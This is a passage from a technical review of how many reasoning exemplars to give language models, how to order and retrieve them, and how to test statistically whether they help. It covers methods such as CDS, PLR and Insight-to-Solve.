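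To compare facts with methods, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write two short paragraphs for each test problem, one with relevant facts and one with a general approach. Neither was supposed to give away the answer. Two small reasoning models gained 7 to 9 points on average from the facts and 10 to 11 from the approach, while a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gained only 2 and 3. These paragraphs fit each problem better than anything a real corpus is likely to contain, so retrieved text would probably help less.

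A system that makes several attempts at a problem can use different material for each one. Wu and colleagues made 100 attempts per problem and got better results on the 2024 AIME and on programming when they used 20 procedures for five attempts each than when they used the best five procedures for 20 attempts each.

In the ThinkRetrieve experiments, exemplars inserted during the reasoning worked clearly better than exemplars placed before it, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models gained from traces placed before the reasoning, and no study has compared the two positions on such models. Developers often cannot choose between the positions, because inserting text partway through requires control over the model's reasoning. Open models allow this, but most commercial services do not, so users of those services have to retrieve exemplars before the model starts.

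## Choosing how many exemplars to use and in what order

GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens left no room for a hundred reasoning traces. Current models can read a hundred thousand tokens or more, so developers have to decide how many exemplars to include and in what order. The policy suggested by early experiments with very long prompts, adding as many exemplars as possible in any order, suits many labelling tasks but is much less reliable for reasoning traces.

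### Many exemplars without traces

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh et al., 2024) reports that giving Google's Gemini 1.5 hundreds of exemplars improved results over few-shot prompts on both classification and generation tasks. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi et al., 2024) studies open models of about 7 billion parameters, mainly versions of Llama 2. Five of its six datasets are for labelling tasks, such as identifying which of 77 requests a bank customer is making, and the sixth is for summarizing chats. None of the six uses reasoning traces. With a version of Llama 2 that could read 80,000 tokens, going from 10 exemplars to 1,000 raised average accuracy on the labelling tasks by 36.8 points.

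The choice and order of exemplars mattered less as their number grew. On the banking task, picking exemplars that shared words with the query raised the score by 51.5 points over random choice with one exemplar, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Reshuffling 1,000 exemplars changed less than half as many answers as reshuffling 10. The exception was grouping exemplars by label, which lowered the score by 25.7 points on a task with 151 labels.

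Bertsch and colleagues also blocked most of the attention between exemplars, so that each could attend only to the first few and to those near it. The new query could still attend to all of them. With blocks of 50 exemplars, the model reached 95% of its normal performance on the banking task. It therefore seems to look up relevant exemplars individually instead of building on them in sequence, which would explain why their order hardly matters.

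Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, which tested two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets, including four reasoning tasks. Methods that selected exemplars by relevance, variety or difficulty beat random selection by a statistically significant margin in only 18 of 216 comparisons. On the reasoning tasks, a random order scored 65.0%, and two orders sorted by similarity to the query scored 64.1% and 64.8%. But these exemplars were pairs of problems and answers, so the results may not apply to exemplars with reasoning traces.

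### Prompts built from the model's own traces

Few tasks come with hundreds of written solutions, so Agarwal and colleagues had the model generate the traces. They used the same answer check as for small fixed sets, but kept every trace that passed. They called this reinforced in-context learning.

*From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16 reasoning tasks, each with 75 labelled problems. Prompts with all 75 problems and their answers averaged 74.2% accuracy. Adding the model's reasoning traces, right or wrong, gave 74.1%. Keeping only the problems the model had solved correctly gave 79.6%, even though the prompt was shorter.

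A few exemplars accounted for much of the benefit. The researchers scored many random subsets to estimate how much each exemplar contributed. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best exemplars did almost as well as all 42. On two other tasks, accuracy peaked with a small set of the best exemplars and fell as weaker ones were added. A larger random set is more likely to include the few exemplars that help, so accuracy can rise with the number of exemplars even if most of them add nothing.

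The paper's own method, BRIDGE, searches for a small, effective subset of exemplars. With that subset in the prompt, the model rewrites its traces for all the training problems, and then both steps are repeated. The average after two rounds was 87.1%, compared with 82.4% when the rewriting was repeated without the search.

### Up to 128 reasoning traces

Chung and colleagues tested whether the findings on labelling tasks also hold for reasoning traces. They compared four non-reasoning models with four reasoning models on classification tasks, mathematics problems and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels. They used at most 128 exemplars because one of their geometry exemplars is about 30 times as long as an exemplar from the banking task.

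The ordinary models improved steadily on classification, but their accuracy on reasoning tasks was unstable and often fell as traces were added, even for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose up to four traces, levelled off and then declined.

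Reasoning models did better, with QwQ-32B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 improving consistently on mathematics. Chung and colleagues describe the smaller Qwen3 models as improving almost steadily too, but those models' scores are more uneven than this description suggests. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the exemplars in their original order.

| Task and model | 16 traces | 32 | 64 | 128 |
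|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | 86.67 | 87.96 | 86.30 | 90.93 |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | 89.63 | 91.11 | 88.56 | 91.48 |
| DetectiveQA, Qwen3-14B | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |
| DetectiveQA, GPT-5.2 | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |

Between 16 and 128 traces, Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 points on geometry, all of it in the last doubling, and lost 3.2 on DetectiveQA. GPT-5.2 gained steadily on DetectiveQA but not at all on geometry. The table has no results for prompts without traces, so it doesn't show whether 16 or 128 traces work better than none. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that changing the number of exemplars rarely lifted strong models above their zero-shot scores, and in other experiments each added trace lowered accuracy.

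As Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens in its own reasoning, possibly because the exemplars saved it some work in finding a method. It still needed that reasoning, since accuracy with 128 traces fell from 73.07% to 65.76% when the researchers switched off its thinking mode.

Prompt length may explain part of the instability. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that adding demonstrations first raised accuracy, then lowered it below the score with no demonstrations. In some of its settings, replacing random demonstrations with much longer retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The paper attributes the declines to both the length itself and distraction from the problem.

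### How much of the gain comes from the traces

A prompt with 128 exemplars contains more questions, answers, reasoning and total text than one with 16. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, Chung and colleagues kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced every reasoning trace with a copy of the first exemplar's. If the model uses the methods in the individual traces, this change should lower its performance.

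| Model | Traces | 16 exemplars | 128 exemplars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matching | 57.62 | 67.01 | 9.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | One trace repeated | 57.62 | 65.76 | 8.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | Matching | 66.18 | 73.07 | 6.89 |
| Qwen3-14B | One trace repeated | 67.01 | 70.56 | 3.55 |

With 16 exemplars, the replacement made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 2.5 points and Qwen3-8B's by 1.3. These drops suggest that the models absorb procedures from the traces, and Chung and colleagues take the result as direct evidence of this. But about half of Qwen3-14B's gain and nearly seven-eighths of Qwen3-8B's remained without matching traces, so most of the smaller model's benefit must have come from something else, such as the questions, the answers or the long prompt itself.

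The drops are also small. On the benchmark's 479 geometry problems, 2.5 points is 12 problems and 1.3 points is six. In another experiment in the paper, changing only the order of 128 exemplars also moved Qwen3-14B's geometry score by 2.5 points.

### Similar problems and familiar traces

For each test question, Chung and colleagues also built one prompt from the training questions with the most similar embeddings and another from those with the least similar. The similar exemplars performed best on the banking task, but on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA they did worse than both the dissimilar exemplars and an unselected set.

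One of their examples shows how similarity can mislead. In the test problem, a right-angled triangle has short sides of 60 and 80, and the altitude to the longest side divides that side into two pieces. The task is to find the length of one piece, which is 64. The retrieved problem also involves finding a length in right-angled triangles, but its triangles all have angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees, so its solution just halves a side twice. That shortcut does not work in the test problem, which needs the Pythagorean theorem or similar triangles.

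This conflicts with the gains from retrieval in ThinkRetrieve and in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*. Those systems inserted only a few items at a time, from collections of tens or hundreds of thousands of problems, where a close match in method is more likely. Chung and colleagues drew dozens of exemplars from the training set of a single task. Even their least similar geometry exemplars were geometry problems, and probably covered more methods than the most similar ones. Upasani and colleagues saw a related pattern on the banking task with Llama 3.1 8B, where similar exemplars worked well in small numbers but random ones held up better in large numbers. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds by adding a few similar exemplars to a large random set, which the software processes once and reuses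 for every query.

Who wrote a trace can matter more than whether it is correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% on geometry with 16 solutions from the dataset and 35.6% with 16 traces it had written itself, even though all of those traces ended in wrong answers. The gap shrank to 3.3 points at 90 exemplars. Chung and colleagues infer that a model makes better use of reasoning in its own style. This is compatible with Gemini's benefit from filtering, since a model's own wrong traces can help more than the dataset's solutions but less than its own correct traces.

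A model's own traces also often work better than a stronger model's. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on number theory, averaged over five random orders of the exemplars.

| Source of the traces | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger Qwen3-14B | 86.26 | 89.55 | 88.19 | 81.15 |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 83.63 | 87.41 | 91.08 | 88.52 |

The stronger model's traces were better in small numbers but much worse at 128. In Chung and colleagues' repeated runs on number theory, Qwen3-14B gained 3.0 to 4.5 points from using its own traces instead of the dataset's, while Qwen3-8B gained only 0.2 to 3.0. This contradicts their claim that stronger models depend less on familiar traces.

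### Why order can matter more with more traces

Because tokens attend only to earlier tokens, the vectors the model computes for an exemplar depend on the exemplars before it. This dependence has little effect if the model uses each exemplar separately, as it seems to in labelling tasks. But if one reasoning trace changes how the model processes the next, a change of order can affect more traces as exemplars are added.

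Chung and colleagues measured the effect of order by putting the same exemplars in five random orders and taking the standard deviation of the accuracies. The standard deviation stayed low on classification tasks but grew with the number of exemplars on reasoning tasks. The pattern was less uniform when they repeated the test with new exemplars. The standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B on geometry and from 0.8 to 1.4 for Qwen3-8B on number theory, but fell from 0.9 to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B. Five orders give only a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

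They propose that a good order moves gradually from one method to the next, like the chapters of a textbook. To measure this, they embed each exemplar with its trace and answer, and treat the ordered list e(1), e(2), …, e(n) as a path through space. At each exemplar between the two ends, the path turns by an angle

θ(i) = the angle between e(i) − e(i−1) and e(i+1) − e(i)

The curvature of the order is the sum of these angles:

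Θ = Σ θ(i), summed from i = 2 to n − 1

Suppose three exemplars A, B and C have embeddings at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. In the order A, B, C, the steps are +1 and +1, which point the same way, so the curvature is 0. In the order A, C, B, the steps are +2 and −1, which point in opposite directions, so the curvature is 180 degrees. Curvature does not depend on the length of the steps. If C were at 100, the order A, B, C would still have a curvature of 0, even though the second step would be 99.

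Across three mathematics tasks, the correlation between curvature and accuracy was −0.55, so smoother orders tended to score higher, though this estimate is based on few orders. Chung and colleagues also suggest that order matters more with more exemplars because a longer random order contains more abrupt turns. But a longer order also contains more gentle turns, and the average turn should differ less between long random orders than between short ones. Curvature alone therefore does not explain why accuracy would vary more between orders as exemplars are added.

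### An algorithm for smooth orders

Checking every order of 128 exemplars is impossible, so Chung and colleagues use an approximation called Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, or CDS. Despite its name, it only arranges exemplars that the developer has already chosen:

1. Embed each exemplar, including its trace and answer.
2. Give each possible step from exemplar i to exemplar j a cost, which is a distance plus an estimated turn. The distance is a fraction of the largest distance in the set. For the turn, find the exemplar m closest to the midpoint between i and j, and measure the angle between the step from i to j and the step from j to m, as a fraction of 180 degrees.
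3. Look for a cheap round trip through all the exemplars. Start by always taking the cheapest next step, then reverse stretches of the route wherever this lowers the total.
4. Cut the round trip at its most expensive step to get an order.
5. Try up to ten starting points and keep the order with the smallest average turning angle.

In the example with three points, the step from A to C adds 2 to the total, the maximum for a step, because it covers the full distance and going to B next, at the midpoint, would mean turning back. The step from C to B adds 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The order A, B, C totals 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the algorithm chooses it over A, C, B. In effect, the estimated turn penalises skipping past an exemplar that lies in between. The whole procedure takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

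The table shows how many points CDS gained or lost compared with the original order.

| Task and model | 16 traces | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | +5.22 | +3.34 | +5.42 | +0.21 |
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | −0.63 | +2.51 | +3.75 | +0.83 |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | −0.37 | +1.48 | +3.48 | +0.37 |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | −1.11 | −0.11 | +1.48 | −0.19 |
| DetectiveQA, GPT-5.2 | 0.00 | +0.65 | +1.29 | +2.60 |
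| DetectiveQA, Qwen3-14B | +0.65 | +1.29 | +2.60 | +2.59 |

CDS raised accuracy in 18 of the 24 cells, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in five. Four of the five losses were on number theory, where scores were already high, and three of the five were with only 16 exemplars. The average gain was 1.6 points. It was largest with 64 exemplars (3.0 points) and fell to 1.1 points with 128. If the effect of order keeps growing as exemplars are added, order should matter most at 128. With a different embedding model, CDS lowered accuracy in six cells, not all of them among the original five.

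The original order is a weak baseline because it is a single order that may happen to be poor. On number theory, Qwen3-14B averaged 86.3%, 88.1%, 88.9% and 91.2% across five random orders of a different set of exemplars, all slightly above the CDS scores. The comparison is loose because the sets differ, but it leaves open whether CDS beats a typical random order on that task.

A better-controlled experiment compared CDS with an order that also kept neighbouring exemplars close together but favoured sharp turns. CDS scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. The evidence that a deliberately abrupt order hurts performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that a smooth order beats an ordinary shuffle.

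### Searching for an order by its score

A developer with labelled problems can instead measure which orders work. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten orders of each of ten exemplar sets on 15 models, the largest open one with 27 billion parameters. Changing the order of a set produced a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average, and changing the set produced 2.3. On the two mathematics benchmarks, with eight exemplars, the standard deviations were 1.4 and 1.7 for order and 2.2 for the set.

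On generation tasks, the order that scored best on a development set, out of 64 to 100 random orders, reached over 95% of the test accuracy of the order that was best on the test set. An average order can come close to this figure. If orders average 70% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 100 will score about 74%, and the average is about 95% of that. About 250 development problems were enough to choose an order, which takes 16,000 model calls for 64 orders. An order chosen for GSM8K did no better than a random one on MATH, where the exemplars are different.

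*PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) searches more selectively. It assigns each exemplar a number θ and builds an order by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining exemplars with probability proportional to exp(θ). It scores a batch of orders on training problems, adjusts the numbers to make orders like the best fifth more likely, and repeats. With 32 exemplars, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1% on GSM8K in the original order, 40.4% with the best of an equal number of random orders, and up to 42.9% with PLR. PLR also led by nearly 5 points with four exemplars, which have only 24 possible orders. With so few orders to search, that advantage probably came from scoring them more reliably.

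### A procedure for choosing the number

The best number of exemplars can differ from one problem to the next. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds exemplars in steps for each problem and asks the model each time whether it is confident enough to answer. It stops when the yes-or-no reply has low entropy, meaning one word is far more likely than the other. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.9% on GSM8K this way, compared with 58.1% for the best fixed number tested. But entropy is also low when "no" is the far more likely reply, and the method also ranks exemplars by relevance, so the gain may not come from the stopping rule.

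Most developers will want one number for the whole task. They can find it by raising the number in steps and comparing each gain with the spread between orders:

1. Set aside at least 250 validation problems, and a separate test set for the final check.
2. Measure accuracy with no exemplars.
3. Try a small set, such as four exemplars, in at least five random orders. Record the mean accuracy and the standard deviation.
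4. Double the number, keeping the earlier exemplars and adding new ones, and measure again in the same way.
5. Stop when the mean rises by less than the larger of the two standard deviations, and go back to the smaller number. If no number beats the empty prompt by more than the spread, use no exemplars.
6. Choose an order for the final set on the validation problems, then measure it once on the test set.

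Chung and colleagues' repeated runs on number theory illustrate the rule. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over five exemplar orders, using the dataset's own solutions.

| Exemplars | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.48 ± 0.81 | 86.33 ± 0.86 |
| 32 | 85.19 ± 0.51 | 88.07 ± 0.34 |
| 64 | 88.04 ± 0.84 | 88.85 ± 0.80 |
| 128 | 86.93 ± 1.42 | 91.19 ± 0.76 |

For Qwen3-8B, the gains of 1.7 and 2.9 points exceed the spread and the score falls at the last step, so the rule correctly selects 64. For Qwen3-14B, the step from 32 to 64 gains 0.78 points against a spread of 0.80, so the rule stops at 32 and misses another 3.1 points at 128. The rule saves tokens, which cost money with every query, but it can stop too early when scores level off before rising again. A developer who can do the extra runs should try one or two more doublings before settling on the smaller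 number.

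## Testing whether exemplars help, and why they can hurt

Adding exemplars to a prompt makes it longer, shows an answer format, and supplies related questions as well as reasoning. If accuracy rises, any of these changes could be the cause, or the gain could be luck on a small benchmark. Results from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether exemplars help current models, partly because the experiments controlled for different things.

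### Controls for a fair test

| Compare the exemplars with | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | The instruction and the grading | The total effect of the exemplars |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | The length of the prompt | The effect of the content |
| The same exemplars with shuffled or corrupted traces | The questions, answers and layout | The effect of the reasoning |
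| No exemplars, but the same total compute | The cost | Whether exemplars are a good use of that compute |

The instruction has to stay the same because it can have a large effect of its own, as "Let's think step by step" did in 2022.

Adding irrelevant text to the prompt tests whether length alone lowers accuracy. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* roughly does this with random passages. Across three models and three benchmarks, they lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average and by 5.0 at worst. But the passages were much shorter than whole reasoning traces, so they show little about the effect of very long prompts.

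Corruption can be mild or severe. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) deletes, reorders or repeats the steps of a trace, or slightly changes its numbers and connecting words. It also uses the same list of exemplars for every model and method on a given dataset. This removes one source of random variation, but results from one list may not hold for another.

To compare prompts with and without exemplars at equal compute, a researcher counts both prompt and output tokens. Without exemplars, the model can use the saved tokens for longer reasoning or for several attempts, from which majority voting selects the most common answer. The output limit must be high enough for the model to finish in every condition.

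### Sampling error

If a model with true accuracy p answers n problems once each, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, this is 9.1 percentage points on 30 problems (one year's AIME set) and 6.5 on 60. The range within two standard errors of the score contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so a score of 50% on 30 problems is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

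Researchers often sample several answers to each problem and average them. With k answers per problem, the standard error becomes

√((V + W/k) / n)

Here q is the model's chance of solving a given problem, V is the variance of q between problems, and W is the average of q(1 − q), the variance between attempts at one problem. Increasing k, the number of attempts per problem, shrinks only W/k. If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. On 30 problems, the standard error then falls from 9.1 points with one attempt per problem to 5.9 with eight, but it cannot fall below 5.3 however many attempts are made. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, repeated attempts do not reduce the error.

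### Paired comparison

Part of this error cancels when both prompts face the same problems, because a hard set lowers both scores. Let b be the number of problems the model solves only with exemplars, and c the number it solves only without them. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Problems that the model solves both times, or fails both times, add nothing to this error. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* gives the counts for Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. The model failed 92 problems only when it had no exemplars, 91 only when it had eight, and 91 both times. The two accuracies are almost identical, and the standard error of their difference is 1.03 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 1.35 points, and it would take about 70% more problems to bring that down to 1.03. Even with pairing,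 if 14% of problems change outcome, as here, it takes about 600 problems for a 3-point difference to be twice its standard error.

For small benchmarks a sign test is more exact. If exemplars make no difference, each changed outcome is equally likely to go either way. The probability that six changes all go in the same direction is then 3%, and for five it is 6%. GPT-5 gained three problems on AIME with retrieved traces, and chance alone would produce a net change that large or larger at least 25% of the time, however the individual outcomes changed. Gemini-2.5-Flash's net gain of 16 problems is unlikely to be chance. Even in the least favourable case, with 28 problems gained and 12 lost, the probability of a difference that large or larger is about 2%.

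Pairing also separates the effect of a prompt from the difficulty of the problems. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), models did worse on clinical texts for which they wrote longer reasoning. Since harder texts tend to get longer reasoning, the researchers compared these scores with zero-shot scores on the same texts. The zero-shot scores fell much less, so difficulty could not explain the whole decline.

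A test that follows from these points has five steps:

1. Fix the instruction, the answer-reading script and the output limit for all conditions.
2. Run every condition in the table above on the same problems, with the same number of attempts.
3. Read a sample of the answers marked wrong in each condition, and count those that hit the output limit.
4. Repeat the test with several exemplar sets, since one set may be unusually good or bad.
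5. Count the problems gained and lost, and report the difference with its paired standard error.

### Random labels and invalid steps

Min, Lyu and colleagues ran the best-known early control experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). When they gave models classification exemplars with randomly chosen labels, accuracy barely fell. They concluded that exemplars help largely by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

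In 2023, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* applied the same idea to reasoning. Exemplars with invalid steps achieved over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones. Keeping the steps relevant to the question and in a sensible order mattered more than making them valid.

Both experiments used models from before the current reasoning models. In a later test, forty exemplars with mistakes nearly halved accuracy on GSM8K, so the two experiments do not show that errors are harmless.

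### An error in reading answers

A flaw in grading made zero-shot prompting look weaker than it was. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested instruction-following models that are not reasoning models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Every prompt included instructions to reason step by step and to box the final answer with a typesetting command. But the common grading programs for GSM8K took the last number in the output. In one case the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program recorded 12. Exemplars reduced such errors because they showed the model how to end its answer.

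When the researchers changed the grading script to read the answer in the box, zero-shot accuracy rose above every score with exemplars. They had not regraded the outputs from prompts with exemplars, so this comparison probably overstates the zero-shot lead. Their later comparisons use the corrected script throughout.

With the old script, they also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx": first the questions, then the questions and reasoning, and finally everything, including the phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage and ended at the uncorrected zero-shot level. Because the old script penalised answers in an unexpected format, this test mainly measures how well the exemplars conveyed the format.

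With the corrected script, the researchers could test more fairly whether better exemplars improve reasoning. They chose eight exemplars from the training set in seven ways: at random, by similarity to the question, by number of steps, and with four algorithms that favour variety or score whole subsets. Most selections scored no higher than zero-shot prompting. A few gained about 0.2 points on GSM8K, or roughly three problems. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, nearly all scored lower than zero-shot prompting.

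The training-set solutions might have been too simple for these models, so the researchers also tried up to four traces from DeepSeek-R1, and solutions by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model. These generally worked better than the training-set solutions but rarely beat zero-shot prompting. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which beat its zero-shot score on MATH when given six of the Qwen2.5-Max solutions. The models also did not start checking their own work as R1 does.

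### Do strong models ignore exemplars?

To test whether the exemplars' content mattered, the researchers replaced half the words with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced all of them. In most settings, these changes hardly affected the accuracy of the 7B, 14B and 72B Qwen2.5 models. The paper concludes that strong models tend to ignore exemplars, and also reports that Qwen2.5-7B gave them little attention weight.

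The paired counts indicate that exemplars affect the models' solutions, but they did harm about as often as they helped. Adding eight exemplars changed the outcome of 183 GSM8K problems for Llama 3.1 8B, and other models showed a similar pattern. The researchers always took the most likely next token, so chance in sampling cannot explain the changes. Low attention weights on the exemplars are weak evidence that they have no effect, because the tokens of the new question may already carry information from them.

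With the corrected script, exemplars clearly raised the accuracy of the weaker models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B), but not of Qwen2.5 1.5B or Llama 3.2 3B. Size alone cannot explain this, since exemplars helped older models with 7 billion parameters but not a newer one with 1.5 billion. The researchers suggest that newer models were trained on far more step-by-step reasoning, but this remains a conjecture because they did not vary the training data.

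Simple exemplars can also lower accuracy. In *TEMPER* (2026), twelve open models averaged 74.9% on GSM8K with eight exemplars and 80.9% with only an instruction to reason. *TEMPER* suggests that simple exemplars restrict how the models reason, but does not test this.

### Retrieved traces that lower accuracy

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, set up a test more favorable to exemplars. As exemplars for each test question, they used DeepSeek-R1's traces for the most similar questions in a collection of 114,000 problems. They tested three Qwen3 models and two "distilled" models, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on R1's traces. The distilled models had therefore already learned the style of the exemplars.

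Adding exemplars lowered accuracy in all five models, on both AIME 2025 and the GPQA-Diamond science questions, and each additional exemplar lowered it further. On AIME, the paper reports a drop of roughly 6–16% with one exemplar and up to 35% with three. On GPQA, the drop was 1–5% with one and 4–8% with three.

Other benchmarks show similar losses. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning by altering real-world rules. On it, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 was always correct without exemplars, but only 88–98% correct with them, depending on the rules.

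Wang and colleagues describe two ways a trace can mislead a model. In what they call semantic misleading, the model treats the new problem as if it were the exemplar and copies the exemplar's steps. Their main example is an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 once each and are divisible by 22. The exemplar used the same digits to make two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then concluded that the digits in odd positions add up to 18, as do those in even positions.

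This conclusion is correct, although the paper treats it as the error. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. They add up to 36, so their difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would make one sum 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Both sums are therefore 18. If the model got the final answer wrong, the mistake was elsewhere, for example in ignoring that the last digit must be even.

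The other failure is in transferring a strategy. In the paper's example, eight people choose from 16 chairs in a row so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The exemplar had a different rule, that no two chosen items may be adjacent, and its solution listed every forbidden pair. The model could usefully have copied the strategy of listing forbidden patterns, which in the new problem are groups of three consecutive chairs. Instead, it applied the exemplar's rule about pairs, which allows only 9 seatings rather than the correct 2,907.

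The two failures overlap, because the model in the chair problem also copied a rule that did not apply. The paper illustrates them with individual cases but does not report how often each occurs, so it does not show how much of the drop in accuracy they explain.

Wang and colleagues tested part of the explanation by letting the model write its trace with one exemplar in the prompt, then removing the exemplar before the model answered. Accuracy was higher than with the exemplar left in, but still below the zero-shot score. Some of the harm therefore arises when the model answers, and the rest must come from the trace.

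The length of the exemplars may also explain part of the drop, though the paper does not test this. The retrieved traces for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, so three of them take up about 18,400. The appendix gives a maximum context length of 32,000 tokens. If that limit covers the prompt and the output together, as it usually does, about 14,000 tokens remain for the model's own reasoning. Three of the longest traces would not fit. Part of the drop could then come from unfinished answers, which would become more common with each added exemplar. The observed drop also grew with each exemplar.

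### Compare, analyse and solve

To prevent copying, Wang and colleagues use an exemplar in separate steps:

1. Compare. The model lists similarities and differences between the exemplar's question and the new one, without solving either.
2. Analyse. It reads the exemplar's trace and extracts only the techniques that should transfer.
3. Solve. It writes its own reasoning for the new problem from this analysis, with the exemplar's trace removed from the prompt.

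They call the method Insight-to-Solve (I2S). An extended version, I2S+, then has the model suggest, review and make corrections for up to three rounds.

The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over five runs. Majority voting uses 3 or 32 attempts at the problem and no exemplars. The first two models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark and model | One attempt | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
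|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025, 14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| GPQA, 7B | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, 14B | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

I2S beat a single attempt in every row, so the same kind of trace that lowered accuracy when placed in the prompt did not lower it when the model worked from an analysis of the trace. I2S was only slightly better than voting over three attempts, by an average of 2.0 points on AIME, which is less than one problem, and 0.2 points on GPQA. With 32 attempts, voting beat I2S+ on AIME for all three models, but I2S+ did better on GPQA for two of them.

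The comparison with voting matches the number of calls that include the question, but not the compute. I2S reads a long trace, but its comparison and analysis may be shorter than full solutions, so it could use more or less compute than a vote of three. The I2S+ scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the best of the three rounds of refinement on the test problems.

Methods without exemplars often did as well as I2S. The 14B model scored 56.7% on AIME when it criticised and revised its own answer, compared with 54.0% with I2S. In four of the six rows, at least one of the paper's two revision methods beat I2S. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gained more from I2S, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME. The paper does not test the three steps with a random exemplar or without one, so the gain might come from planning before solving rather than from the trace.

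### Advice from model developers

DeepSeek advises R1 users to leave exemplars out, as it did in its own evaluations. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts, according to Wang and colleagues, who cited it in August 2025.

These two warnings differ. OpenAI's recommendation does not by itself rule out exemplars, because a chain-of-thought prompt can be just an instruction such as "think step by step", which a reasoning model does not need. Both warnings date from 2025 and concern models that the two companies have since replaced, so developers should check the guide for the model they use and still run their own test.

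### Tasks in which the exemplars define the rule

Other tasks require exemplars because only the exemplars reveal the rule. For example, a prompt might show several lists of numbers, each with a transformed version, and ask the model to transform a new list in the same way. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine benchmarks of this kind. The exemplars contained only inputs and outputs, so the experiment shows whether a model should write reasoning before it answers, not whether exemplars should contain reasoning.

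Answering directly beat reasoning first by an average of 5.1 points. On the two benchmarks where the researchers could vary the number of exemplars, the gap widened as they added more.

One possible cause of the lower accuracy is that the reasoning separates the answer from the exemplars. To test this, the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. In another test, they moved the model's reasoning ahead of the exemplars, so the answer came straight after the new question. This improved accuracy, but not to the level of direct answering.

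The reasoning was also often wrong. On MiniSCAN, a task of translating made-up words, models that reasoned first gave the correct answer 16.7% of the time, but found the correct rule and could apply it in only 5.3% of cases. Zheng and colleagues infer that models often recognise a pattern without being able to state it, and that a wrongly stated rule then interferes with their answers.

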